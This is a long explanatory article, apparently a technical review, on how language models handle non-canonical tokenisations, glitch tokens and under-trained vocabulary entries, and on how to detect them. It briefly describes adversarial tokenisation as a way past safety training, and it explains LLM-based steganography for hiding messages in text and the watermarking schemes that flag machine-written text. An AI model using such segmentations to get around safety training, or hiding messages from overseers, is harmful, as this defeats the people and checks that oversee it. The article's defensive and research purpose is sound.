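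The arithmetic result is striking, but the case for single characters in string manipulation is weaker than these tasks make it look. One of the 20 benchmarks, CUTE, also asks models to manipulate strings, at the level of letters, words and sentences. Llama lost 15.3 points on it with single-character input. The benefit seems to depend on the task, and nobody has yet shown how to choose the best segmentation automatically. (Tolerance of unusual segmentations has another use, in repairing glitch tokens: software can replace a faulty token's ID with smaller pieces.)

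### Why tuned models cope and base models don't

A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it on instructions and good replies, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and usually add other training after that. Zheng and colleagues gave models from before and after these stages instructions split into single-character tokens. The base models produced near-gibberish such as "Yoou" and "haviin", and at most 32% of their words appeared in a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

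To find out which part of fine-tuning mattered, the researchers trained a small Llama model several times, changing one thing each time. With the normal procedure, 79% of the words in its replies were on the list. Replacing the chat template with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels did not seriously reduce this share. It fell to 7% when they removed the template altogether, so that the reply followed the instruction without a break, and to 18% when they kept the template but filled it with two halves of one continuous text. The model needed both a marked boundary and a reply that was a separate turn.

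Their explanation is that both types of model recognise the words but treat the odd segmentation as bad spelling. A base model continues in the same style and soon writes nonsense, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently however badly the user writes. Two further tests fit this account. When asked to repeat a fragmented word and correct any typos, Llama's base model was right 90.8% of the time and its tuned model 92.0%. When asked which of two words was misspelled, one being misspelled and the other only fragmented, the base model scored 48.2% and the tuned model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows the models can't reliably tell the two apart. The doubled letters in the base model's output make it plausible that it writes nonsense because it mistakes fragmented words for misspelled ones, but the tests don't prove it.

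The underlying ability seems to build up earlier. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) followed OLMo-2-7B through its training and compared its internal state at the end of a prompt under different segmentations. The states grew more alike during pre-training in every layer they plotted except the last, but never became identical. On programming problems, success with fragmented prompts rose slowly during pre-training and jumped at supervised fine-tuning. Success with canonical prompts followed the same pattern but stayed higher throughout. Some fragmented prompts led to correct programs that ordinary sampling had missed.

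### Weaker results outside English

Almost all of this evidence is in English. Zheng and colleagues also tried Qwen on two Chinese benchmarks, where single-character input cost it 3.6 and 2.0 points. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a much wider test, with 27 languages, six tasks and three instruction-tuned models. These are the average losses, as a share of each model's normal score:

| Model | Random segmentation | Single characters |
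|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The same Llama model lost 12.3% on random segmentations in the English study. The tasks and the sampling method differ, so language may not account for the whole gap. But the differences between languages within the new study are also large. Qwen3 stayed close to its normal accuracy in English even when the text was split very finely, while its accuracy in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian fell much further.

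Longer input can't fully explain these losses. Where the token boundaries fall evidently also matters in some languages, though hardly at all in others. When Ghosh and Jyothi used only segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical one, accuracy on science questions fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic. It barely changed in English, from 88.0% to 87.9%, and rose slightly in French.

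The study also complicates two patterns from the English work. Random segmentation hurt written answers more than multiple-choice ones, the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues found, although Gemma matched their pattern when the input was split into single characters. Stronger models also weren't always more robust, since Gemma had the best normal scores but lost more than Qwen3 on single characters. Size did help within the Qwen3 family. On mathematics problems, random segmentation lowered scores by 21.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16.2% for the 14-billion one, though their normal scores were about the same.

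### Who can send one

Non-canonical input matters for security because a model's safety behaviour may not carry over to it. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that safety training covers unusual segmentations less well than canonical ones, as summarised in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026).

An attacker must be able to submit token IDs directly to exploit this, so a service that accepts only text removes the problem. The usual chat interfaces accept only text, even in the middle of a conversation. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes how a server behind the Chat Completions API, a widely used text interface, rebuilds the whole prompt from the stored messages at every turn and encodes it again, without reusing the IDs the model generated earlier.

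A company that offers an open-weight model through its own web service can refuse requests that contain token IDs, or decode the IDs to text and re-encode it before passing it to the model.

Non-canonical input can also arise without an attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that some developers remove entries from a finished model's vocabulary, or replace its tokeniser to suit a new language. The changed tokeniser then splits familiar words into token sequences that were absent from the model's training data.

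### Training on random segmentations

One remedy is to show the model many segmentations during training. The idea comes from machine translation and wasn't developed to stop attacks. Taku Kudo's subword regularisation (2018) samples from the possible segmentations of each training sentence. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita introduced in 2020, runs the normal merging loop but skips some merges at random. If the loop skips l + o in "lower", "low" can't form either, and the word ends up split into l, o, w, er. Both methods improved translation.

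Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested the idea as a defence. They started with StochasTok, a recent method that repeatedly picks a token and splits it into two smaller ones from the vocabulary. StochasTok can't produce every segmentation. Llama's vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution", but neither "revol" nor "volution", so no series of two-way splits turns "revolution" into those three pieces. StochasTok also produces some segmentations far more often than others. They therefore built alternatives, including Uniform-K, which chooses with equal probability among all segmentations that have a given number of extra cuts.

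They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". They then tested it on 500 questions, first with canonical segmentation and then with random segmentation.

| Method | Extra cuts per token in training | Accuracy, canonical | Points lost, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 0 | 94.0% | 29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | 11.7 |
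| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | 0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | 4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | 0.6 |

One extra cut for every two tokens almost eliminated the loss without reducing normal accuracy or adding work when the model runs. Deliberately chosen segmentations remained harder to defend against. Under the most damaging ones found, accuracy fell to 6.1% after canonical training and to 69.6% after training with Uniform-K, so the defence helped a lot but did not fully restore accuracy.

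Random segmentation does more harm to performance on normal text when it is used from the start of training. In a test on a very small model, with 50 million parameters, pre-training with random instead of canonical segmentation raised perplexity on normal text from 29.8 to 53.1 but lowered it on fragmented text from 474.7 to 30.3 (lower perplexity means better prediction). The randomly segmented model also did slightly worse on ordinary benchmarks. It had to spread its predictions over many ways of writing each word, which fine-tuning can avoid by fragmenting only the question and leaving the answer canonical.

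Changing only the prompt has a smaller effect. Steger and colleagues placed ten solved examples before each question and fragmented those examples too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on fragmented letter questions rose from 70.3% to as much as 81.8%, but most gains on general benchmarks were small.

Ghosh and Jyothi also tried fine-tuning, with much smaller gains. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, with up to 30 segmentations of each, and tested it in all their languages. The best version raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random segmentations. The relative loss from random segmentation hardly changed, from 8.5% to 8.6%. Training on the canonical version repeated 30 times gave most of the improvement, so the model mainly got better at the task. They call the method an effective mitigation, but their figures don't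 really support that. Their learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, was a fortieth of the one Steger and colleagues started from, which may partly explain the smaller gains. The stronger results from Steger and colleagues come from spelling questions of the same type as the training data, so it isn't clear how well they would carry over to ordinary conversation.

### When a model's output doesn't re-encode to the same IDs

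Models produce non-canonical sequences themselves. A model picks one token at a time, and the result need not match what the tokeniser would produce from the finished text. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the IDs 9673 and 20908 decode to "consistent", but encoding that word again gives the single ID 173878.

Such mismatches affect few tokens but many texts. Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, generated 1,000 texts of each length with each of three models. These are the shares of texts with at least one mismatch:

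| Length in tokens | Llama-2-7b (English) | Swallow-7b (Japanese) | Qwen2.5-7b (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Mismatches involved only about 0.2 to 0.6% of the tokens in Yan and Murawaki's samples. Dong and Qin found lower rates in a newer audit of four models solving arithmetic and school mathematics problems. At most 5.2% of outputs and 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting, and excluding one small Qwen model, at most 0.39% of outputs changed. The two studies' counts aren't directly comparable. Yan and Murawaki sampled freely from base models, and some of their Llama-2 mismatches came from start-of-text and end-of-text markers. Dong and Qin excluded outputs that spelled out a special token in ordinary tokens or stopped partway through a character.

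Some mismatches also disappear as the text continues. If a character such as 誕 needs two tokens, the text is invalid after the first token and correct after the second. Among the tokens that caused a mismatch when they appeared, 88% in Qwen2.5 and 82% in Swallow no longer caused one by the end of the text, compared with 9% in Llama-2. A program that checks for mismatches too early will therefore raise false alarms.

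A mismatch matters in steganography, which hides a secret message in ordinary-looking text, though it makes no difference to most readers because the words are the same. The sender uses a language model and lets the message's bits determine each next token. The receiver runs the same model over the text and reads the bits back from the tokens. If the sender's model generated " no" and "body" but the receiver's tokeniser produces " nobody", the receiver reads the wrong bits and may misread everything after them. In Yan and Murawaki's tests with 128-bit messages, about 10% of extractions failed with Llama-2, 7% with Qwen2.5 and 5% with Swallow.

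Their solution checks every candidate token before the sender chooses one, and removes any that would change when decoded and re-encoded. The receiver removes the same candidates, so the two always agree. This makes extraction fully reliable, but the tokeniser has to run for every candidate at every step. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) leaves generation unchanged and instead has the receiver's program follow several possible segmentations of the text in parallel.

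Watermarks, which let a detector recognise machine-written text, have a similar problem. A common type makes the model favour a secret set of tokens, and the detector re-encodes the text and counts how many of them appear. A few wrong tokens only weaken that count. A watermark that carries a message, such as a user's number, is more fragile. The scheme in *Look It Up* (2026) stores one bit in each token, so a single extra or missing token shifts every later bit and usually ruins the message. The scheme therefore checks after each new token that re-encoding the text gives the same number of tokens. For ordinary watermarks, Yan and Murawaki wait a few tokens to see whether a mismatch disappears, and go back and choose a different token if it doesn't. They report that this makes watermarks easier to detect.

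Re-encoding can also disturb training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and the trainer makes the tokens of good answers more likely. A trainer that receives only text has to re-encode it, and may then adjust tokens the model never chose. Dong and Qin split about one token in 25 in a small model's answers, which changed a training update about 0.56 times as much as switching to a different batch of answers did. Real re-encoding changes far fewer tokens. Even when a tenth of the tokens were split throughout training, accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

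Investigators face the same limitation when a log stores only text. Encoding that text again gives the canonical token IDs, even if the model received or produced different ones. If a caller sent an unusual segmentation, or someone had trained the model to emit fragmented output, the evidence would be in the original IDs, which are available only if the service saved them at the time.

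## How glitch tokens arise and what they do

Even the canonical tokenisation of a plain string can cause errors if it contains an under-trained token, meaning one that appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. A glitch token is one that makes the model fail at a simple task, such as repeating the token. Under-training can cause this behaviour, and the two often occur together, but a token can be under-trained without being a glitch token, or the reverse.

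### SolidGoldMagikarp and davidjl

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found glitch tokens by accident while clustering the token embeddings of GPT models, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*. When they looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster, the same few strings kept coming up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Web searches turned up nothing useful, so they asked ChatGPT, which read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

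They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave the few thousand suspicious ones to ChatGPT. This narrowed the list to 374. The researchers classed 241 of these as "merely confused", often because they were pieces of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website". The other 133 or so made the models stall, insult the user or produce an unrelated word.

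Many of the strings seemed to come from Reddit threads, the back ends of online shops and the log files of online games. Several were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one post at a time. Willison (2023) reports in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the user davidjl123 had posted there 163,477 times. The name appears often enough on such pages that a tokeniser trained on them gives it a token.

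GPT-4 uses a different vocabulary, which fixed most of these cases. *SmartyHeaderCode*, a follow-up post, shows that the newer tokeniser splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", all common tokens that GPT-4 handles well. But " davidjl" still had its own token, and Willison reported that GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". He gives its ID as 23282, which is its ID in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 vocabulary. *SmartyHeaderCode* places it somewhere between 98,000 and 99,999 in GPT-4's cl100k_base, where 23282 is a different token.

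### What training does to an unused row

Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the models had hardly seen these tokens in training. That is a good guess, given how training updates the two embedding tables.

During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text. For each number in the model, the training program calculates a gradient, which is how fast the error would grow if that number increased, and then changes the number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The model looks up a row of the input table only if that row's token occurs in the batch. If the token doesn't occur, its row can't affect the error, so the row's gradient is zero.

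The output table is different, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary at every position. A token's score is the dot product of its output row with the hidden state h, the vector that the model has computed at that position. A standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient for a token's output row is then:

the sum over all positions of (p − y) × h

Here p is the probability the model gave the token, and y is 1 if that token came next and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first token is correct. Then p − y is −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. Training moves each row against its gradient, so the correct token's row moves towards h and the other two move away from it.

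A token that never occurs in the training data is never the correct next token, so training only pushes its row of the output matrix away from the model's hidden states. Because all such tokens receive nearly the same updates, Land and Bartolo expect their rows to end up pointing in a similar direction that gives the tokens very low scores in any context.

Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. In the usual version, each step multiplies a weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, that factor is 0.99997, so an unused input row loses half its length about every 23,000 steps and has about 5% left after 100,000. Developers normally lower the learning rate during training, and if it averages half the starting value, about 22% is left after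 100,000 steps. Rows in regular use shrink too, but their gradient updates keep rebuilding them.

Not every model follows this pattern. The first version of OLMo, an open research model, had no weight decay on its embeddings, so an unused input row kept its random starting values. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to weights that the model used in that step, which leaves unused rows short but not close to zero. OLMo v1.7 does decay its embeddings, and Land and Bartolo found that the embeddings of its untrained tokens had lengths near zero. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins's technical follow-up, had already suggested that glitch tokens might still be near their starting values.

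Some models, including GPT-2, Gemma and Command R, use one table for both input and output ("tied" embeddings). An unused row in a tied table still changes, because the model scores it at every position and training pushes it away along with the other unused rows. When the tables are separate ("untied"), training pushes only the output row this way, and the input row decays or stays the same. In both designs the unused rows tend to end up close to each other, which is consistent with the clumps that Rumbelow and Watkins noticed.

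To repeat a token, the model has to recognise it from its row in the input table, then use its row in the output table to give it the highest score. If a token was absent from training, its input row contains no information about the text it stands for, and its output row keeps its score low. Some tokens have only one of these problems. The start-of-text token in AI21's Jamba model clearly appeared in training as an input, but the model never has to produce it, and Land and Bartolo could not raise its output probability above about one in 100 million.

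### Where the unused entries come from

Apart from vocabulary size, the biggest factor Land and Bartolo found was a mismatch between the text used to train the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX-20B and OLMo v1.7 allow a nearly controlled comparison because they share a tokeniser. GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on the same dataset as the tokeniser, and only 10 of its 993 most suspicious tokens failed a repetition test. OLMo v1.7 was trained on different data, and 178 of 993 failed. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J and Phi-2, which reuse GPT-2's tokeniser, but was not among the confirmed failures in GPT-2.

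A single document can be enough to create a token. The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for code, published their tokeniser's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace individual tokens to their sources. One document that demonstrated very long variable names in Java produced several long tokens made of Latin words run together. A file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect, produced "Ostschwizertütsch", the name of a variety of Swiss German.

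Sometimes the mismatch is in how single characters are handled. GPT-2's tokens for the tab and the carriage return look untrained, although many real files contain both characters. Land and Bartolo suspect that the text went through different clean-up steps in training than in use. The 01.AI model Yi has tokens such as "nConsequently", probably because software turned a line break, written as \n, into a plain n.

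Under-trained tokens spread when developers reuse a vocabulary. Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3 all build on the cl100k_base vocabulary, and its token " ForCanBeConverted" is under-trained in all three. The cl100k_base splitting pattern adds to the problem by letting a token begin with a punctuation mark, as in "$PostalCodesNL". Such a token appears only when that exact mark comes directly before the word, so even text about Dutch postal codes will seldom contain it.

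Fragments, the intermediate pieces that BPE leaves in the vocabulary, are another large group. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* traces several of them with counts from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data:

| Token | GPT-2 ID | Occurrences as a token |
|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 17629 | 13 |
| " practitioners" | 24068 | 14,646 |
| " practitioner" | 32110 | 9,942 |
| " TheNitrome" | 42089 | 0 |
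| " TheNitromeFan" | 42090 | 0 |

The text "practition" is common, but the token " practition" almost never reaches the model, because the tokeniser nearly always merges it into something longer. Most of the 13 exceptions are misspellings or stray line breaks. The misspelling "practitionerr" becomes " practition" and "err", rather than the longest match, " practitioner", followed by "r". This is because the tokeniser applies earlier merges first, and the ID of "err", 8056, shows that its merge comes long before the one that makes " practitioner". An ordinary typing error can therefore produce a token that the model has rarely encountered.

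Neighbouring IDs often reveal that one token is a fragment of another. " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" have consecutive IDs, which suggests that the shorter string almost never appeared outside the longer one. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* expresses doubt that developers deliberately removed the text behind most glitch tokens. Deliberate removal isn't needed to explain the zero count for " practition", which is a fragment. But " TheNitromeFan" is a whole name and also has a count of zero, so the tokeniser's data must have contained something that OpenWebText lacks. It is less certain that GPT-2's own data lacked it too, since OpenWebText is only a reconstruction of that data.

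Some vocabulary entries are unreachable, meaning the tokeniser never produces their ID from any text. The cause is usually a configuration error or a conflict between learned and manually added tokens. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all clearly untrained. StableLM2 adopted cl100k_base but splits numbers into single digits, which made the multi-digit tokens unreachable.

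The rest are unused bytes and reserved slots. The unused bytes include values that never occur in UTF-8 and, in the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral tokenisers, byte tokens for plain English letters that duplicate the normal ones. Developers often leave spare control tokens for later use, and Jamba has 1,542. GPT-J has 143 dummy entries that serve only to round its table up to 50,400.

A tokeniser can also lack tokens it needs. Three of the purpose-built tokenisers in *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenisers, have no token for some byte values because the training program included only bytes that occurred in its English sample. StarCoder2's tokeniser has no token for the byte F1 and replaces it with the end-of-text token.

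Anyone can type a forgotten username or a fragment with a spelling mistake. To use unreachable entries or impossible bytes, an attacker must be able to submit token IDs directly. The same is true of reserved slots if the software handles control tokens correctly.

Rare entries can also reveal information about the tokeniser's training data, as the tokens from r/counting did. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests whether a particular dataset was part of that data by measuring how much of the dataset is covered by rare tokens. Common tokens are weak evidence because they would exist anyway. Deleting the rare tokens weakens the signal, but the way the tokeniser then splits the text can still reveal that the dataset was used.

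### Tokens that stop in the middle of a character

Some byte-level tokens begin or end partway through a character, as the pieces of 誕 do. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted 1,224 of these incomplete tokens in Llama 3.1 and 2,956 in Command-R. Incomplete tokens can cause failures even when they are well trained.

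An incomplete token forms valid text only next to a token that supplies the missing bytes. In training it appears beside the same few tokens, and the researchers suspected that it comes to depend on them. To test this, they built "improbable bigrams", pairs of incomplete tokens that complete each other but rarely appear together. One example is サーミ能, which mixes Japanese phonetic characters with a Chinese one. The tokeniser splits the character ミ (bytes E3 83 9F), putting E3 83 at the end of one token and 9F at the start of the next.

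They ranked each vocabulary by how well trained its tokens seemed and used only the upper half. Each pair had to combine different scripts, and the tokeniser had to produce exactly those two tokens from the text, so that any user could produce the pair by typing. A phrase counted as a failure only if the model could not reproduce it under any of four differently worded prompts. For comparison, they replaced each incomplete token with a complete one that was slightly less well trained.

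They then tested the same phrases in a non-canonical tokenisation that kept each character whole. サーミ能 became サー, ミ and 能. These are the failure rates for 100 phrases per model (71 for Mistral-Nemo):

| Model | Improbable bigrams | Complete-token pairs | Same phrases, characters kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
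| Mistral-Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the more convincing comparison. The complete-token pairs did not have to mix scripts, so they could have been easier simply because they looked more like normal text. The last column uses the same phrases but keeps their characters whole. This gives the model more tokens to reproduce, in a sequence it has never seen, yet failures fell sharply in three models and by about a third in EXAONE. They rose slightly in Command-R, and Jang and colleagues could not establish why. Its vocabulary is about twice as large as the others', which may have affected how well it learned the individual tokens.

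These models date from 2024, and they fail on odd phrases that few people would type by chance. But Llama 3.1 alone allows about 71,000 pairs of incomplete tokens, so listing the pairs that cause failures is much harder than listing single glitch tokens. The researchers suggest preventing the problem before training by removing incomplete tokens from the vocabulary or forbidding merges that cross character boundaries.

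### What models do when they meet one

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, sorted the failures of seven models into five types. These are the shares for three of them when asked to repeat a glitch token:

| Response | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 53.2% | 72.4% | 29.7% |
| Repeating or querying the request | 24.4% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
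| Small spelling mistake | 12.8% | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| Unrelated text | 9.7% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| Saying it can't do the task | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The large share of random characters is less dramatic than it sounds, because Li and colleagues use that label for tokens made only of punctuation. A model asked to repeat a string of brackets and quotation marks may simply lose track of where the string ends. *SmartyHeaderCode* leaves such tokens out for this reason. In one of the GPT-4 cases in the last row, the model refused to repeat a slur, which is not really a fault in the token.

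A model asked to repeat or spell a glitch token may produce a different word. GPT-3.5 repeated " davidjl" as "justice" and spelled "PostalCodesNL" as N-O-V-E-M-B-E-R. The GPT-3 model that Rumbelow and Watkins tested turned "InstoreAndOnline" into "Institute" and "Instruction", so it had evidently learned something about how the token begins. Asked to repeat " attRot", the same model started spelling out "hollow" and then got stuck in an endless loop of "byellowbyellow". Land and Bartolo saw similar loops in OpenAI's models before GPT-4o, along with cases where a model gave the wrong string and then could not tell it from the right one. In Li and colleagues' tests, answers averaged 199 tokens for glitch tokens and 59 for normal tokens.

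How a token behaves depends on the model as well as the vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* reports a test in which models were asked to repeat 85 anomalous tokens, with three examples of repetition in the prompt. The largest GPT-2 model repeated 43 of them, the smallest 18 and GPT-J 17, although all three models have those tokens in their vocabularies.

These failures resemble "undefined behaviour" in programming, meaning operations whose results a language's rules don't define, in one respect. Training likewise doesn't set a particular response to a token missing from the training data, so the outcome depends on accidents such as the starting values of the token's embedding row and the wording of the prompt. In a language like C, undefined behaviour can also corrupt memory or let an attacker run code. A glitch token does neither, because the network still runs its normal calculations on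 an uninformative vector and outputs normal tokens. Harm comes only if a person or program acts on the wrong answer.

Some responses to glitch tokens are consistent. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", ChatGPT answered "Followers" over many attempts, and a couple of weeks later, after OpenAI had changed the model, it answered "406". Other responses varied even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable token. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", a GPT-3 model answered "You are not a robot" about half the time and "You are a banana" the other half. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally probable, so tiny rounding errors changed which one the model picked.

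Newer models fail in less colourful ways. Tang and colleagues give the example of "fortawesome", a single token that belongs to a well-known library of icons. Asked about it, a model described a game about building forts, but it answered correctly when the name had a space in the middle. They also tested five models on 2,000 glitch tokens each, with three practical tasks: answering a question about something with that name, copying the string exactly and completing a code identifier. Average accuracy was 44%, 40% and 53%. An error of this kind in a product name or a database field is easy to overlook, and it can do more damage than an obvious insult. (Tang and colleagues also link glitch tokens to unsafe output.)

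### How often glitch tokens occur in real text

Li and colleagues counted glitch tokens in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. Averaged over the seven models, glitch tokens made up 3.4%, 2.1% and 2.2% of the tokens in these collections, or roughly one in every 30 to 50. A page of text would contain several.

That rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that glitch tokens are missing from training data, but Li and colleagues' definition explains most of the conflict. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. A model can understand a word and still miscount its letters. Their examples include "wurden", one of the most common verb forms in German, and "doesn", the first part of "doesn't". Tang and colleagues use the same three tasks and classify between 12% and 20% of the vocabulary as glitch tokens in models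 released up to 2026, whereas Land and Bartolo's stricter test typically confirms 0.1% to 1%.

The 2% figure is therefore a historical measure of how often models from 2023 encountered a token they could not fully spell out or measure. Users must run into tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp" far less often, since such tokens are rare in text almost by definition.

### The Claude Opus 5 episode

Tang and colleagues name Claude Opus 5 as a current model with glitch tokens, but their source, a July 2026 forum post titled *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a different behaviour. The poster sent Claude only the words "see the below" followed by a dash, and Claude replied with strange passages that looked like other people's prompts. The poster at first suspected a leak of private messages, but came to think that Claude was treating the message as unfinished and writing the rest of it. When asked where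 the text came from, Claude consistently said the user had sent it.

*I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reports a closely related effect, measured in 1,369 API calls. A message of three dashes, which marks a dividing line in the formatting language Markdown, often produced a whole essay or short story. Two dashes, which have no such meaning, got a sensible reply that the message looked empty. A "##" heading mark also produced long documents, but the HTML code for the same dividing line did not.

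In one direct test of the cause, the blogger sent Claude the opening lines of a web page's settings block, ending in the word "post". Some replies began with "_id:" or "_title:", which turn "post" into "post_id:" or "post_title:". Claude was continuing the user's text from the exact character where it stopped.

The system prompt made the biggest difference. Without one, Claude responded to three dashes with a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls. The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" didn't help, as Claude still produced a document in 9 of 12 calls. When the prompt said it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it produced none in 24 calls. The samples are small, and the blogger had Claude run the probes itself, but the difference between 9 in 12 and 0 in 24 is too large to attribute to chance.

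An under-trained token is a poor explanation for this pattern. Dashes and heading marks are among the most common strings in web text, and several different strings had the same effect. A sentence elsewhere in the prompt also removed the effect. The behaviour suggests instead that the model misidentifies where the user's turn ends. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's embeddings, so nobody outside the company can check them directly.

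Tang and colleagues also cite a bug report about an endless loop in GPT-6. A loop alone doesn't identify a glitch token, because other faults can cause loops too. A better test is to send the suspected token in several unrelated prompts, then send the same text split into other tokens, and see whether the failure occurs only when the suspected token is present.

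## Finding glitch tokens

Prompting a model about every token in its vocabulary is slow. In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) needed an average of 27 hours per model to put every token through several tasks on a workstation with two A100 graphics processors. Most detectors therefore shortlist tokens using a signal that is faster to compute, then prompt the model only about those.

### Sorting the vocabulary

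Land and Bartolo's method has three stages, and the first doesn't run the model. Their program decodes each token ID to text, encodes that text again and checks whether the same ID comes back. If it doesn't, the token is unreachable. Tokens that hold only part of a character don't decode to valid text, so the program lists them separately. It also lists control tokens separately, recognising them by the angle or square brackets around their names.

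The program doesn't test partial characters and unreachable tokens any further, because it can't automatically build a text prompt around them. Some of them may be well trained. OLMo's tokeniser has more than 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, yet many of these appear in the model's training data. This mismatch arose partly because an update to the tokeniser library changed how it behaved.

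This stage takes almost no compute, and Land and Bartolo recommend that developers run it as soon as they have built a tokeniser. It revealed configuration errors in several released models, including HTML tags in Gemma's vocabulary that the tokeniser always split up. Google's Gemma team fixed that error after receiving the report.

### Measuring the embeddings

The second stage ranks the remaining tokens by how untrained their embedding rows look. Training pushes the output rows of unused tokens in roughly the same direction, so the method needs a sample of that direction. Land and Bartolo take tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as reserved slots or bytes that never occur in UTF-8, and average their output rows to get a reference vector u:

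u = (the sum of the output rows of the n reference tokens) / n

They then calculate the cosine distance between u and the output row E_i of every token i:

distance(i) = 1 − (E_i · u) / (‖E_i‖ × ‖u‖)

The fraction divides the dot product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths (norms). The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. Suppose the reference tokens have the rows (1, 3) and (3, 1), so u is (2, 2). A token with the row (5, 5) is at distance 0 and looks untrained, although its row is longer than u. A token with the row (1, −1) is at distance 1.

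If the model has a separate input table, there is a simpler indicator, the norm of the token's input row:

‖E_i‖ = the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries

Weight decay shrinks the input embeddings of unused tokens, so a token whose embedding has a small norm may be undertrained. This check needs no reference tokens, but it depends on how the developers applied weight decay, which they often don't document. It also treats a start-of-text token as trained, since that token constantly appears in the input even if the model never has to predict it. Land and Bartolo use the norm for models with separate input and output embedding tables, and the cosine distance for models that share one table.

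In some models, notably Gemma, all the rows point in similar directions, which could make the cosine measure less able to distinguish them. Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average row and, separately, removing the strongest shared direction, but neither helped consistently. For Gemma 2B, the uncorrected measure led to 3,161 confirmed tokens, subtracting the average row led to 3,310, and removing the strongest shared direction led to 2,889.

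### Confirming the suspects

The third stage tests the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly and gives 19 examples with the token itself, so the model only has to continue the pattern. The second asks what the token means, after an example in which the answer starts by quoting the word. The third is the token repeated several times in a row. The model generates three tokens after each prompt. If the target token's probability is below 1% at all nine positions, the program confirms it as a glitch token.

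The threshold is strict enough to miss some tokens that a model nearly always gets wrong. For example, a token is not confirmed if the model gives it a probability of 5% and a wrong token 90%. The prompts can also make a well-trained token look like a glitch token. Some models answer in English even when the word is foreign, so the word can get a very low probability because the model keeps translating it.

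Land and Bartolo checked the procedure on OLMo v1.7, whose developers gave them the number of times each token occurred in training. Their indicators tracked those counts across ten orders of magnitude. They also ran the prompts on 49,575 tokens instead of only the shortlist, and 191 failed. The shortlist, made up of the 993 tokens (2%) with the smallest input norms, contained 175 of those failures, or 92%. Shortlists based on other indicators contained between 177 and 179.

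The full study covered 24 models. These seven cover the range:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
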